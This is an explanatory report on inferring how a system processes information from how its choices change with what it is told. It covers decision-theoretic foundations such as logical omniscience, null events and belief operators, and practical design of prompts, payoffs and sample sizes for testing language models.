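# Inferring how an AI system processes information from how its choices change with what it is told

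## What is being inferred, and from what

A choice depends on what the chooser wants and believes, so economists and philosophers use choices as evidence about beliefs. One line of work in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, also uses the way choices change with information to infer how the chooser processes that information. An observer gives a system (a person, a firm or a computer program) some statements, records what it chooses, repeats this with other statements, and looks for an account of the system's beliefs and inferences that fits the whole record. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1990s for idealised agents and then for agents that miss some of what follows from their knowledge. Since 2024, researchers have applied related tests to large language models, the programs that answer written prompts after training on large amounts of text.

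### The basic terms

A traveller can take a bus or a taxi to the station to catch a train. The bus is free with her pass, and the taxi costs 20 dollars. If she waits for a bus that never comes, she misses the train and pays 100 dollars for a new ticket. Two facts are relevant to her choice: whether today is a public holiday and whether the bus is running. Each of the four possible combinations is a *state*, a complete description of how the relevant facts might be. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. Taking the taxi costs 20 dollars in all four states. Waiting for the bus costs nothing in the two states where it runs and 100 dollars in the two where it does not.

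The statements the traveller hears or reads before she chooses make up her *information set*, which is empty if she learns nothing. For a language model, the information set is the part of the prompt that gives the facts of the case, as opposed to instructions about the form of the answer. The traveller's *conditional preference* given an information set is the ranking of acts that her choices show after she receives it.

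Her *belief* is the probability she attaches to each state. Suppose she wants to minimize her average cost, and let p be her probability that the bus runs. Waiting costs her 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the taxi fare when p is above 0.8. An observer who knows the costs and sees her wait can conclude that p is at least 0.8. If a new ticket cost only 40 dollars, the observer could conclude only that p is at least 0.5. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a study of how language models decide on clinical evidence, faces this difficulty because one choice fits different losses under different beliefs. To recover the losses, an observer therefore needs to know the beliefs.

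The information the traveller acts on can also differ from the information she receives. Suppose she relies on a quick glance at a cluttered notice board. On days when the bus is running, she gets the impression that it is running 90 per cent of the time. On days when it is not, she still gets that impression 30 per cent of the time. These probabilities make up her *information structure*, which gives the chance, in each state, of each signal that she goes on to act on. If the bus runs on 70 per cent of days, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) puts her belief that it is running at 0.875 after a favourable impression and 0.25 after an unfavourable one. She waits in the first case and takes a taxi in the second. The observer never sees her impressions, but can count that she waits on 90 per cent of the days with a bus and 30 per cent of the days without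 one. The observer can use those frequencies to recover the part of the information structure that affects her choice, but cannot distinguish between two impressions that both lead her to take a taxi.

### From one preference to many

Ordinary decision theory starts from a single preference. In the theory of subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in axioms in 1954, the analyst begins with the agent's ranking of all acts before any information arrives. If that ranking meets certain conditions, the analyst can extract from it a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome. The response to information then follows by calculation. Write $S(I)$ for the set of states in which every statement in the information set $I$ is true. On receiving $I$, the agent strikes out every state outside $S(I)$ and ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly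 when

$$\sum_{s \in S(I)} P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s \in S(I)} P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

Information enters the formula only through $S(I)$. Two information sets that are true in the same possible states are *logically equivalent*, and the theory predicts the same choices after both. It therefore rules out a *framing effect*, in which choices differ after logically equivalent information (the term also covers different choices in problems with equivalent payoffs). Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, traced this restriction to treating a piece of information as only the set of states it leaves open. Neither Bayes' rule nor the adding up of utilities across states causes the restriction.

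Lipman's own approach reverses the order. The analyst starts with many conditional preferences, one for each information set, and has to work out how they are related. Each preference represents the agent's final view of the problem, after whatever thinking the agent has done. Only the analyst needs to know how the agent would have responded to other information. Lipman credits Luce and Krantz (1971) with the first explicit use of a family of conditional preferences in place of a single one, and he notes that in 1996 Stephen Morris used how preferences vary with information to recover what an agent treats as certain.

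Suppose an observer could see the traveller choose after each of four information sets:

| Information set | States left open | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | all four | bus |
| "Today is a public holiday." | holiday with a bus, holiday without a bus | bus |
| "Today is a public holiday." "If today is a public holiday, no bus runs today." | holiday without a bus | bus |
| "Today is a public holiday." "No bus runs today." | holiday without a bus | taxi |

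The fourth row is evidence against two explanations that the third row alone would suggest, that the traveller distrusts what she hears or that she does not much mind missing the train. In the fourth row she acts on a plain statement about the bus and pays 20 dollars to avoid missing the train. The last two information sets leave the same single state open, so no assignment of probabilities and utilities to the four states can make her strictly prefer the bus after one and the taxi after the other. The difference is that in the third row she has to make a small inference, from a holiday and a rule about holidays, that there is no bus. Either she did not make this inference or she never had both premises, perhaps because she skipped a sentence or doubted the rule. An observer would need to see her choices under further information sets to tell which.

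Lipman acknowledges a drawback of this reversal. He assumes so little about how the rankings relate to one another that the observer must collect a great many of them, and it is unclear whether anyone can observe enough of a single agent's conditional preferences to test the model conclusively.

### The square-root box

The inference about the bus is easy, but Lipman's main example involves one that almost nobody can make on the spot. A person chooses between 100 dollars and a box containing f(1) dollars. A blackboard defines f(x) as 0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that f(1) is 200. The person can read this definition, knows what a square root is and may even have mathematics textbooks to hand, but it is still hard to imagine that he knows what is in the box.

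A standard state space nevertheless predicts that he does. Each state in that framework is a complete and logically consistent description. The digits of the square root of 2 follow from arithmetic, so they are the same in every state, and the box contains 200 dollars in every state where the rule on the blackboard holds. Taking the box therefore pays 200 dollars in every state, so in the model it is the same act as accepting a certain 200 dollars, and anyone who prefers more money to less must take it. The analyst also cannot represent the person's obvious uncertainty by adjusting his probabilities, because the box is empty in no state, and a set with no states in it always has probability zero.

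The same argument applies beyond square roots, and *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents* gives its general form. In a model of possible worlds, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent learns p, and p logically implies q. Then p is true in all those worlds. If those worlds are consistent, q is true in them too, so the agent also knows q. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is called *logical omniscience*. For example, an agent that knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference would know all the theorems.

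The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1975 that a theorist who works with states must either accept this result or allow some logically inconsistent states. Savage had seen the problem earlier. In a 1967 passage that Lipman quotes, he wondered whether the theory could do without the assumption. He was inclined to think that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it. Lipman chose to allow inconsistent states and derived them from the agent's choices.

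Offering a sure 100 dollars as the alternative to the box is a weak test of whether someone has worked out the digit. A person who thinks the ten possible digits equally likely gives the box a nine-in-ten chance of holding 200 dollars, an average of 180, and will probably take it, just as an omniscient agent would. Only a refusal of the box is informative, because it shows that the person thinks the box might be empty. If the sure sum rises to 190 dollars, the omniscient agent still takes the box, but a person who is guessing, and does not enjoy risk for its own sake, takes the money. Suppose someone then tells the guesser that the box holds 200 dollars, and he switches to the box. That statement already followed from what was on the blackboard, so his switch is a framing effect, and it indicates that he had not worked out the digit.

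### What language models add

Memory makes it hard to compare a human subject's choices under different information. The traveller who has heard that no bus runs today cannot then choose as though she had not heard it. If she faces the third and fourth information sets in succession, she may notice that they are equivalent and make her answers agree. Experimenters usually avoid this by giving different versions to different people, but the comparison then describes the group and may not hold for any individual in it.

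A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the text in its context window, which is the prompt and whatever has followed it. If the observer opens a new context and no memory feature carries text across, earlier exchanges don't affect the answer. The same model can therefore receive the rule about holidays in one context, the plain statement about the bus in a second and neither in a third. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in each of three domains. Few human subjects would answer 8,000 questions, and the earlier questions would influence the later answers of any who did. Separate contexts also let an observer ask for a model's belief separately from the decision that the belief should explain. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*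 (2026), the prompt that asks for a probability contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. The researchers run it five times per case, each time in a new context, and average the answers.

Because a model's answers usually involve some random sampling, the same prompt can produce different choices, and the observer then works with frequencies. There is sometimes a shortcut. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses the model's own distribution over the options, which lies behind any single choice, and proves that this gives the same answer in the long run as averaging many choices, with less noise. (The "model belief" of the title is this distribution over options. It is not a belief about the state.)

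Even with a fresh context, the observer does not fully control what the system knows, because no prompt can remove what the model learned in training. A model trained on the digits of the square root of 2, for example, would be a poor subject for Lipman's box. There is also a question about what counts as the same system. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model (a set of weights) from an instance (the model together with a particular text in its context). Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and two runs from the same prompt can arrive at different views. In the two models they tested for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a given case was associated with the particular reasoning that preceded the answer. An observer who pools many contexts is therefore describing the model, and may be wrong about any one run.

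### Predicting choices and explaining them

On the *interpretationist* view, a system has beliefs when attributing them to it predicts its actions well. Smolin and Wilder quote a version from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The best-known defence of the view is Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). Dennett predicts an agent's behaviour by first assuming that it believes everything its beliefs imply, then relaxing that assumption as the evidence requires, but he set aside the hard cases of limited inference, which Lipman's box illustrates.

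The main objection is that successful prediction does not show how a system works inside. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types out its next line. It would answer as sensibly as a person while only looking things up. Block was arguing about intelligence, and a published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Inferences drawn from choices still face a difficulty, because two systems could choose alike after every information set through different internal processes. Dennett himself separated the pattern in an agent's behaviour from any matching pattern in its brain, and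 held that one can doubt the pattern in the brain without doubting the one in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder likewise grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that language models believe anything.

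## Designing the prompts, choices and payoffs

### The unknown and the information about it

The observer first chooses a question that the model is uncertain about and that has a checkable answer. In one of Smolin and Wilder's three domains, the question is whether a patient in a United States health survey has chronic kidney disease. The observer can infer the model's belief without knowing the true answer, because a belief can be mistaken, but needs the answer to find out whether a piece of information is actually relevant to the question and how much of its value the model uses. A question with two possible answers keeps the task simple, because a single probability describes the whole belief. The case should also be absent from the model's training data.

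In many recent experiments, the unknown is instead whether the model's own answer to a factual question is correct. The model can answer or abstain, and the observer compares its decision with its confidence. Such answers are easy to check, but the observer has less control over the evidence behind them because most of it comes from training.

Next the observer lists the statements that a prompt could contain. The kidney profile that Smolin and Wilder print has 12 entries, such as age, body mass index and whether the patient reports diabetes. Each entry can be present or absent, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible information sets, too many to test with repeated sampling. A small design for the kidney case might use these:

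| Information set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| (no facts about the patient) | the belief the model starts from |
| "The patient is 70." | the effect of age alone |
| "The patient has diabetes." | the effect of diabetes alone |
| Both of these statements | whether the model uses both when it has both |
| "The patient has neither diabetes nor hypertension." Compare with two sentences, one denying each condition. | a framing effect between logically equivalent sets |
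| "The patient weighs 70.5 kg and is 1.70 m tall." Compare with the same statement plus "The patient's body mass index is 24.4." | the effect of stating a consequence |

A patient's height and weight determine their body mass index, but different heights and weights can give the same index. A model can therefore reasonably choose differently when given only the index. If the prompt already gives the height and weight, and adding the index changes the choice, the model may not have worked the index out. The added sentence might also change the choice just by drawing attention to the patient's build. A prompt that repeats the height and weight would test that explanation.

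### The acts and the threshold

Two acts are usually enough, but which one has the higher payoff must depend on the state. Choices that hardly vary reveal little about beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, for example, models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision, and in some settings they almost always deferred.

Suppose that accepting a bet gains r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not, while declining pays nothing. A model that gives the disease probability p and maximizes its average score should accept when

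$$p\,r - (1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge t = \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Smolin and Wilder set r at 19, 9, 4 and 2, which puts the threshold t at 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent. They also wrote two other versions of each problem. One gives the threshold directly. The other makes the loss from failing to screen a sick patient r times the loss from screening a healthy one. The expected loss is then p × r without screening and 1 − p with it, so the threshold is again 1/(r + 1). If choices at the same r differ between versions, there is a framing effect.

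Abstention experiments usually fix the gain and vary the loss. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. Dividing these payoffs by λ turns them into a bet with r = 1/λ, so the threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 100 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure.

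The formula assumes that the model cares only about its average score. A model that dislikes risk would decline some bets that would raise that score, and an observer using the formula would underestimate its belief. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason why weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same act in another version. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, and *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models choose to answer, found that it barely affected performance.

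### Separating belief from utility

Suppose a model flags a patient for screening after a prompt that states no payoffs. It may have assigned disease a probability of 0.3 and applied a threshold of 0.2, which treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. It would make the same choice if it assigned a probability of 0.6 and applied a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

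Varying the payoffs separates the two explanations, provided that the model takes the stated payoffs as its own:

| Gain r | Threshold | Choice if belief is 0.3 | Choice if belief is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | accept | accept |
| 4 | 20% | accept | accept |
| 2 | 33.3% | decline | accept |
| 1 | 50% | decline | accept |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | decline | decline |

A model that accepts a bet with a threshold of 20 per cent and declines one at 33.3 per cent has a belief between those values. More bets in that interval would narrow the range. The bets must also cover the beliefs the model is likely to hold, and Smolin and Wilder's four thresholds suit some of their cases better than others. About 18 per cent of their kidney test cases had the disease. In their cases from Werewolf, a game in which some players have a hidden hostile role, about 48 per cent of the players in question were werewolves.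 A model with a belief near 48 per cent would accept all four bets, and the bets alone would show only that its belief was at least one third.

The observer must also assume that each outcome has the same value to the model whichever information set it receives. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that without this restriction any pattern of choices has a trivial explanation. The observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model did in each case and 0 to everything else, which explains the choices without attributing any beliefs to the model. A practical precaution is to keep the wording of the payoffs identical when the information changes.

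### Checking that the model adopts the payoffs

In several experiments, the payoffs in the prompt had little effect on models' choices. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points and found that the abstention rate barely changed. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that fitted the model's own stated confidence ranged from 12 to 62 per cent. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern for 11 leading models and penalties from 1 to 100.

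A model may also abstain more when offered the option, without responding to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts that stated the threshold for answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should, if anything, have increased it. Someone who tested only one threshold could have mistaken the high abstention rate for caution.

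In *I-CALM*, GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 points left the share of errors among its answers at about 42 per cent, while raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5 per cent. The model still answered some questions at the higher reward, although a model that maximized its score would have abstained every time, because abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1.

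Averages can be misleading in bargaining games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave 12 models a fixed schedule of offers to accept or reject and changed what they received for rejecting. Only one model moved its rejection threshold to the level the payoffs implied. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved in the wrong direction. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points in all 540 games when rejecting would have guaranteed it 40. Another model's threshold matched the usual human one rather than the one its payoffs implied, so its choices probably reflect a memorized convention.

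Newer and stronger models may follow instructed thresholds more closely. In Smolin and Wilder's kidney, Werewolf and forecasting problems, GPT-5.6 Terra switched actions close to the thresholds, while weaker models strayed further from them. Those problems also concern facts outside the model. Bets on such facts are probably a better test than abstention, because models have a habit of answering, which training may have reinforced, and this makes them less likely to abstain.

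An observer can test for adoption by stating the probability in the prompt and checking whether the choice switches at the right payoff. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it how likely the answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. But when the prompt offered abstention without stating a probability, and Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. A model that responds to payoffs when given a probability can therefore neglect them when it has to estimate the probability itself.

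Stating the probability in the prompt can also make a model's choices more consistent. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fitted a single set of costs in 74.6 per cent of cases under the plain prompt, and in 99.2 per cent when the prompt included the true probability. The costs that best explained its decisions also changed, and the inferred cost of deferral was higher.

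Another check does not require the model to state a probability. A model that accepts a bet with a threshold of 33.3 per cent should also accept one with a threshold of 10 per cent, whatever it believes, so long as the payoff text does not alter the belief. Moon tested five thresholds and found reversals of this pattern on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and on 40.1 per cent for the worst model. Random sampling can produce some reversals, and a model that declines every bet produces none. The observer should therefore look for both few reversals and a clear switch from accepting to declining somewhere in the range.

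### Wording that changes the starting belief

Words that the observer intends as framing can change what the model believes before it considers the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, studied this in language models used as surrogates, which are stand-ins that predict the results of expensive experiments. They gave each model a few points from a hidden function and asked for its value elsewhere, keeping the points fixed and changing only the description. One prompt described the type of function as unknown. Others named the correct family (such as linear or quadratic), named the correct family and gave its exact parameters, or named a wrong family. Predictions fit better and took the right shape more often when the prompt named the correct family, and got worse in both respects when it named a wrong one. Telling the model only that the function was nonlinear had little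 effect on the fit.

Lei and Cooper call such a description an *effective prior*, meaning that it systematically shifts predictions while the observations stay the same. They do not claim that the model applies Bayes' rule. However, the name of a function family gives the model information about the world, so in this report's terms it belongs in the information set. A model that responds to the name may just be using what it has been told.

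Their second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers gave six models two points from a bell-shaped or S-shaped curve and collected 50 completions per condition at a sampling temperature of 1. One prompt included a warning that many functions of the stated family could still fit so few points. A control prompt included a warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food. When each query had its own context, the relevant warning shifted the predictions substantially, while the food warning left them close to those from a neutral prompt. The relevant warning adds no information in the logical sense, because it follows from the two points and the stated family, so its effect is a framing effect. The warning had less effect when the model answered all the queries in one reply, because each value depended partly on the values before it.

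To see how a shift in the starting belief can mislead an observer, write p₀ for the belief before a piece of evidence and L for how many times more probable that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Suppose the evidence triples the model's odds, so L = 3. Under a wording that leaves the model at p₀ = 0.2, the evidence raises its belief to about 0.43. Under a wording that starts it at 0.4, the same evidence raises its belief to about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the model declines in the first case and accepts in the second. An observer who compares only these two choices might wrongly conclude that the model used the evidence in one prompt and neglected it in the other. Experimenters can avoid this error by running every wording both with and without the evidence, estimating the belief each time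 from where the model switches between bets, and comparing the changes in the odds.

Instructions about the acts can also change a model's confidence in the answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt that introduced abstention on 1,000 multiple-choice questions included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. This warning could lower a model's confidence in every option, so its abstentions could reflect lower confidence as well as a stricter threshold for answering.

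Payoff text could shift beliefs too, since a heavy penalty for missing a disease may suggest that the patient is at risk. The evidence so far indicates that the effect on stated beliefs is small. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed across the penalties they tested. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports very similar cost estimates whether or not the prompt asking for a probability also specified the costs.

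### Controls for format and sampling

Paraphrasing a rule can change choices more than changing the payoffs does. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon's models abstained 20 per cent of the time under the original wording, and 35 and 10 per cent under two paraphrases. An observer should therefore pair each of several wordings with every information set, so that information sets are compared under the same wording. A prompt's length may also affect behaviour. To control for this, the observer can replace an added piece of information with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as Lei and Cooper's warning about food. The order of the statements should vary too, because Lei and Cooper found that reordering the same observations could change predictions.

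A model may favour whichever option comes first. In Smolin and Wilder's kidney prompts, option A is always to screen the patient or accept the bet, so a fixed bias towards A would look like a lower threshold. Moon avoided this problem in some tests by averaging over both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes how to check for the bias directly, by offering the model two options it is indifferent between and reading the probability it assigns to each label. Without a bias towards the first option, each probability should be one half.

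Sampling *temperature* controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each word. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable word, so repeating a prompt produces essentially the same choice and doesn't show how close the decision was. At higher temperatures the choice varies, and the temperature affects how often the model makes each choice. If a model that answers with a single word accepts a bet 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds of acceptance, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the rate to 69 per cent. The observer must therefore use the same temperature for every information set and report it.

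Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can change both its belief and how it acts on that belief. When Wang and colleagues turned on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2, its average stated confidence on the hard questions fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The share of decisions that fitted its stated confidence under high penalties also fell, from 18 to 12 per cent. A study that uses the model both with and without reasoning should therefore treat the two as separate conditions. When reasoning is on, each sampled answer needs its own newly generated reasoning. If shared reasoning accounts for half the variation, as in Smolin and Wilder's test, five answers from each of five pieces of reasoning carry about as much information as eight independent answers (by the standard correction for clustered data, 25 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 8.3).

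Some replies will contain no usable choice. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all 16 of the model's replies to it were readable, which retained every case for some models but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Discarding replies is risky if the model gives unreadable ones more often when it is unsure. Suppose 60 out of 100 replies accept a bet, 30 decline it and 10 are unreadable. The acceptance rate is 67 per cent among readable replies, but it could be anywhere from 60 to 70 per cent if every choice were known, so reporting that range is safer. Lei and Cooper applied one parsing rule to every condition and treated differences in the number of invalid replies as an effect of the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models reply that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, and separately reported how often they did so.

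How a study defines a choice can affect its result. Under the original wording, Moon's main grader, a language model, classified 12.7 per cent of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7 per cent as abstentions not declared there. A rule that looked only for a declaration in the first sentence would have missed the second group.

### How many samples to take

The last step is to run each prompt repeatedly, in a new context each time, and count the choices. Suppose the observer wants to tell an acceptance rate of 0.6 after one information set from a rate of 0.7 after another. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a formula for comparing two proportions. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, the number of samples per condition is

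$$n = \frac{\left[z_1\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The usual values are z₁ = 1.960, which allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and z₂ = 0.842, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. Here p̄ is 0.65, and the calculation is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.960\sqrt{0.455} + 0.842\sqrt{0.45}\right]^2}{0.1^2} = \frac{(1.322+0.565)^2}{0.01} \approx 356.$$

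To tell 0.6 from 0.7, the observer needs about 356 usable replies per information set, or 712 across the two sets. Telling 0.6 from 0.65 would take about 1,470 per set. With only 50 per set, the observer could reliably tell 0.6 from 0.85 but would miss the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 about four times in five.

These numbers limit the size of the design. Eight information sets, four payoffs, three wordings and two option orders make 192 different prompts, and 356 replies to each would total 68,352 for a single patient. An observer who only wants the average effect of the information can spread the replies over the wordings and orders. Sixty replies to each of the 192 prompts give 360 for every combination of information and payoff, and 11,520 in all. Each information set then has the same mix of wordings and orders, so the sets can be compared fairly.

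A design with many comparisons will produce some apparent differences by chance. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before the main run and required stronger evidence from each test to account for the number of tests. More replies about one patient make the estimate for that patient more precise but do not show how the model treats other patients. An observer who wants to describe the model's behaviour across a domain has to use part of the budget for new cases.

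## Finding what a system treats as certain

Suppose the traveller hears that no bus runs today and takes a taxi. An observer can test how firmly she believes it by raising the prize for waiting in the states where the bus does run. If waiting would earn her 1,000 dollars in those states and still cost her 100 in the others, she should wait whenever her probability of a bus is above about 7 per cent. With a prize of a million dollars, she should wait if it is above about 1 in 12,500. If she takes the taxi however large the prize, the outcomes in the states where the bus runs do not affect her choice, and she is treating it as certain that there is no bus.

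Morris (1996) built a general method on this idea in *The logic of belief and belief change*. He showed how the logical properties of an agent's beliefs, such as whether it is certain of its own certainties, relate to properties of its ranking of acts. The method finds only what a system is certain of, so measuring a partial belief, such as one of 70 per cent, requires other tests.

### Null events and the belief operator

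A state in this method also settles which messages reach the system. In each state s, the system therefore has a conditional preference based on whatever it learns there. Asheim (2000), in *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences*, restates Morris's definitions in this form. Take an event F, which is a set of states, and write $x_F z$ for the act that has the outcomes of x in F and the outcomes of z everywhere else. F is a *null event* at s if

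$$x_F z \sim_s y_F z \quad \text{for all acts } x, y, z,$$

where $\sim_s$ means that the system is indifferent in state s. In other words, no change to the outcomes inside F ever affects its ranking. The system is certain of an event E when everything outside E is null. The *belief operator* B collects the states in which this is so:

$$B(E) = \{\,s : \text{the complement of } E \text{ is null at } s\,\}.$$

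The operator also yields C(s), the set of states that the system considers possible in s. A state t belongs to C(s) if the system is not certain, in s, that t is false, or equivalently, if the outcome in t can affect a choice made in s. With a finite number of states, the observer can also recover the operator from these sets, because the system is certain of E in s exactly when C(s) lies inside E.

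An agent that maximizes expected utility over finitely many states is certain of an event when it gives that event probability one, as Morris (1994) noted in *Alternative Notions of Knowledge*. He also raised a harder case, in which an agent ranks acts by one probability distribution and consults a second only to break ties. If the first distribution gives an event E probability one and the second does not, states outside E can still break a tie, so they are not null and the agent is not certain of E in the strict sense. Asheim proposes a weaker notion of belief, on which the first distribution is enough for such an agent. The payoffs in an experiment determine which of these notions it tests.

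### What each property of belief requires of choices

In the table below, an outcome "matters" in a state if changing it can alter the system's ranking of acts there.

| Property of belief | Condition on the possible states | Condition on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: the system is certain of E and certain of F exactly when it is certain of "E and F" | none | indifference is transitive |
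| Consistency: it is never certain of a contradiction | C(s) is never empty | in every state, it strictly prefers some act to another |
| Truth: whatever it is certain of is true | s is in C(s) | the outcome in the actual state matters there |
| Positive introspection: if it is certain of E, it is certain that it is | if t is in C(s), then C(t) lies inside C(s) | if the outcome in t matters in s, every outcome that matters in t also matters in s |
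| Negative introspection: if it is not certain of E, it is certain that it is not | if t is in C(s), then C(s) lies inside C(t) | if the outcome in t matters in s, every outcome that matters in s also matters in t |

Conjunction holds, meaning that a system certain of E and of F is also certain of "E and F", because the observer can change outcomes in two steps. The system is indifferent to a change in outcomes outside E and to a further change outside F. By transitivity, it is indifferent to both changes combined, which can change the outcome in every state outside "E and F".

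Asheim points out that something can be certain under this operator and still be false. If the traveller is certain that no bus is coming when one is on its way, the actual state is among those she ignores. The observer can detect this error only by knowing the actual state.

Savage's axioms restrict a system's preferences within a single state, while the introspection properties compare its preferences across states. An agent can therefore satisfy the axioms and still be unsure of its own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives the example of someone who does not know whether his preferences treat a banking crisis in 2008 as certain or only as very probable. He lacks positive introspection if they treat it as certain and negative introspection if they do not. Morris supplied further axioms that make an agent certain of its beliefs, but according to the same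 paper, he did not find them persuasive as requirements of rationality.

Asheim and Søvik (2003), in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, guarantee both kinds of introspection by requiring the agent to have the same preferences in every state it considers possible as it has now. The same outcomes then matter in all those states, so C(t) equals C(s) whenever t is in C(s).

### A message that did not arrive

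A lost suitcase is in zone 1, 2 or 3 of a station concourse. The west camera covers zones 1 and 2, and the east camera covers zones 2 and 3. Each camera sends a message whenever the suitcase is in its view and at no other time. Suppose that an observer has tested a system's choices in each state and found these sets of possible states:

| Zone | Messages that arrive | Zones considered possible | Events the system is certain of |
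|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west | {1, 2} | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | west and east | {2} | {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | east | {2, 3} | {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |

The last column lists every event that contains the set to its left. Reading the column by event instead of by zone gives the belief operator: B({2}) = {2}, B({1, 2}) = {1, 2} and B({2, 3}) = {2, 3}. The system is never certain of {1}, {3} or {1, 3}.

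Truth holds because each zone is in its own set of possibilities. Positive introspection also holds. In zone 1, for example, the system considers zone 2 possible, and the set for zone 2, {2}, lies inside the set for zone 1, {1, 2}.

Negative introspection fails. The system is not certain of {2} when the suitcase is in zone 1 or zone 3, so the event "the system is not certain of {2}" is {1, 3}. But the system is never certain of {1, 3}. So when the suitcase is in zone 1, the system is not certain of {2}, and it is also not certain that it is not certain of {2}.

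The system fails because it draws no conclusion from the message that did not arrive. When only the west camera reports, the system concludes that the suitcase is in zone 1 or 2. But if the suitcase were in zone 2, the east camera would have reported too, so the suitcase must be in zone 1. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, includes this error among the common ones in processing information, and opens with Sherlock Holmes's remark about the dog that did nothing in the night-time.

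Geanakoplos also shows how the error can lead to losses. In his example, which has the same three sets, zone 2 has probability 3/7 and zones 1 and 3 each have probability 2/7. A bet wins 1 in zone 2 and loses 1 in either of the others. In zone 1, the system gives zone 2 a probability of 3/5 and expects to gain 1/5, so it bets. It bets in zone 3 for the same reason, and in zone 2 because it is sure to win. Since it always bets, it loses 1/7 on average. A system that received no messages would decline the bet and lose nothing. A system that took the silences into account would bet only in zone 2 and gain 3/7 on average.

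Whether negative introspection fails also depends on the observer's list of states. If the system thinks the east camera might be broken, the lack of a message from that camera is compatible with zone 2, and the system is right to treat both zones as possible. The list then needs extra states in which a camera is broken. With those included, the system can consider the same set of states possible in every state where only the west message arrives, and negative introspection can hold. An experimenter testing for the error should therefore say in the prompt that the cameras never fail.

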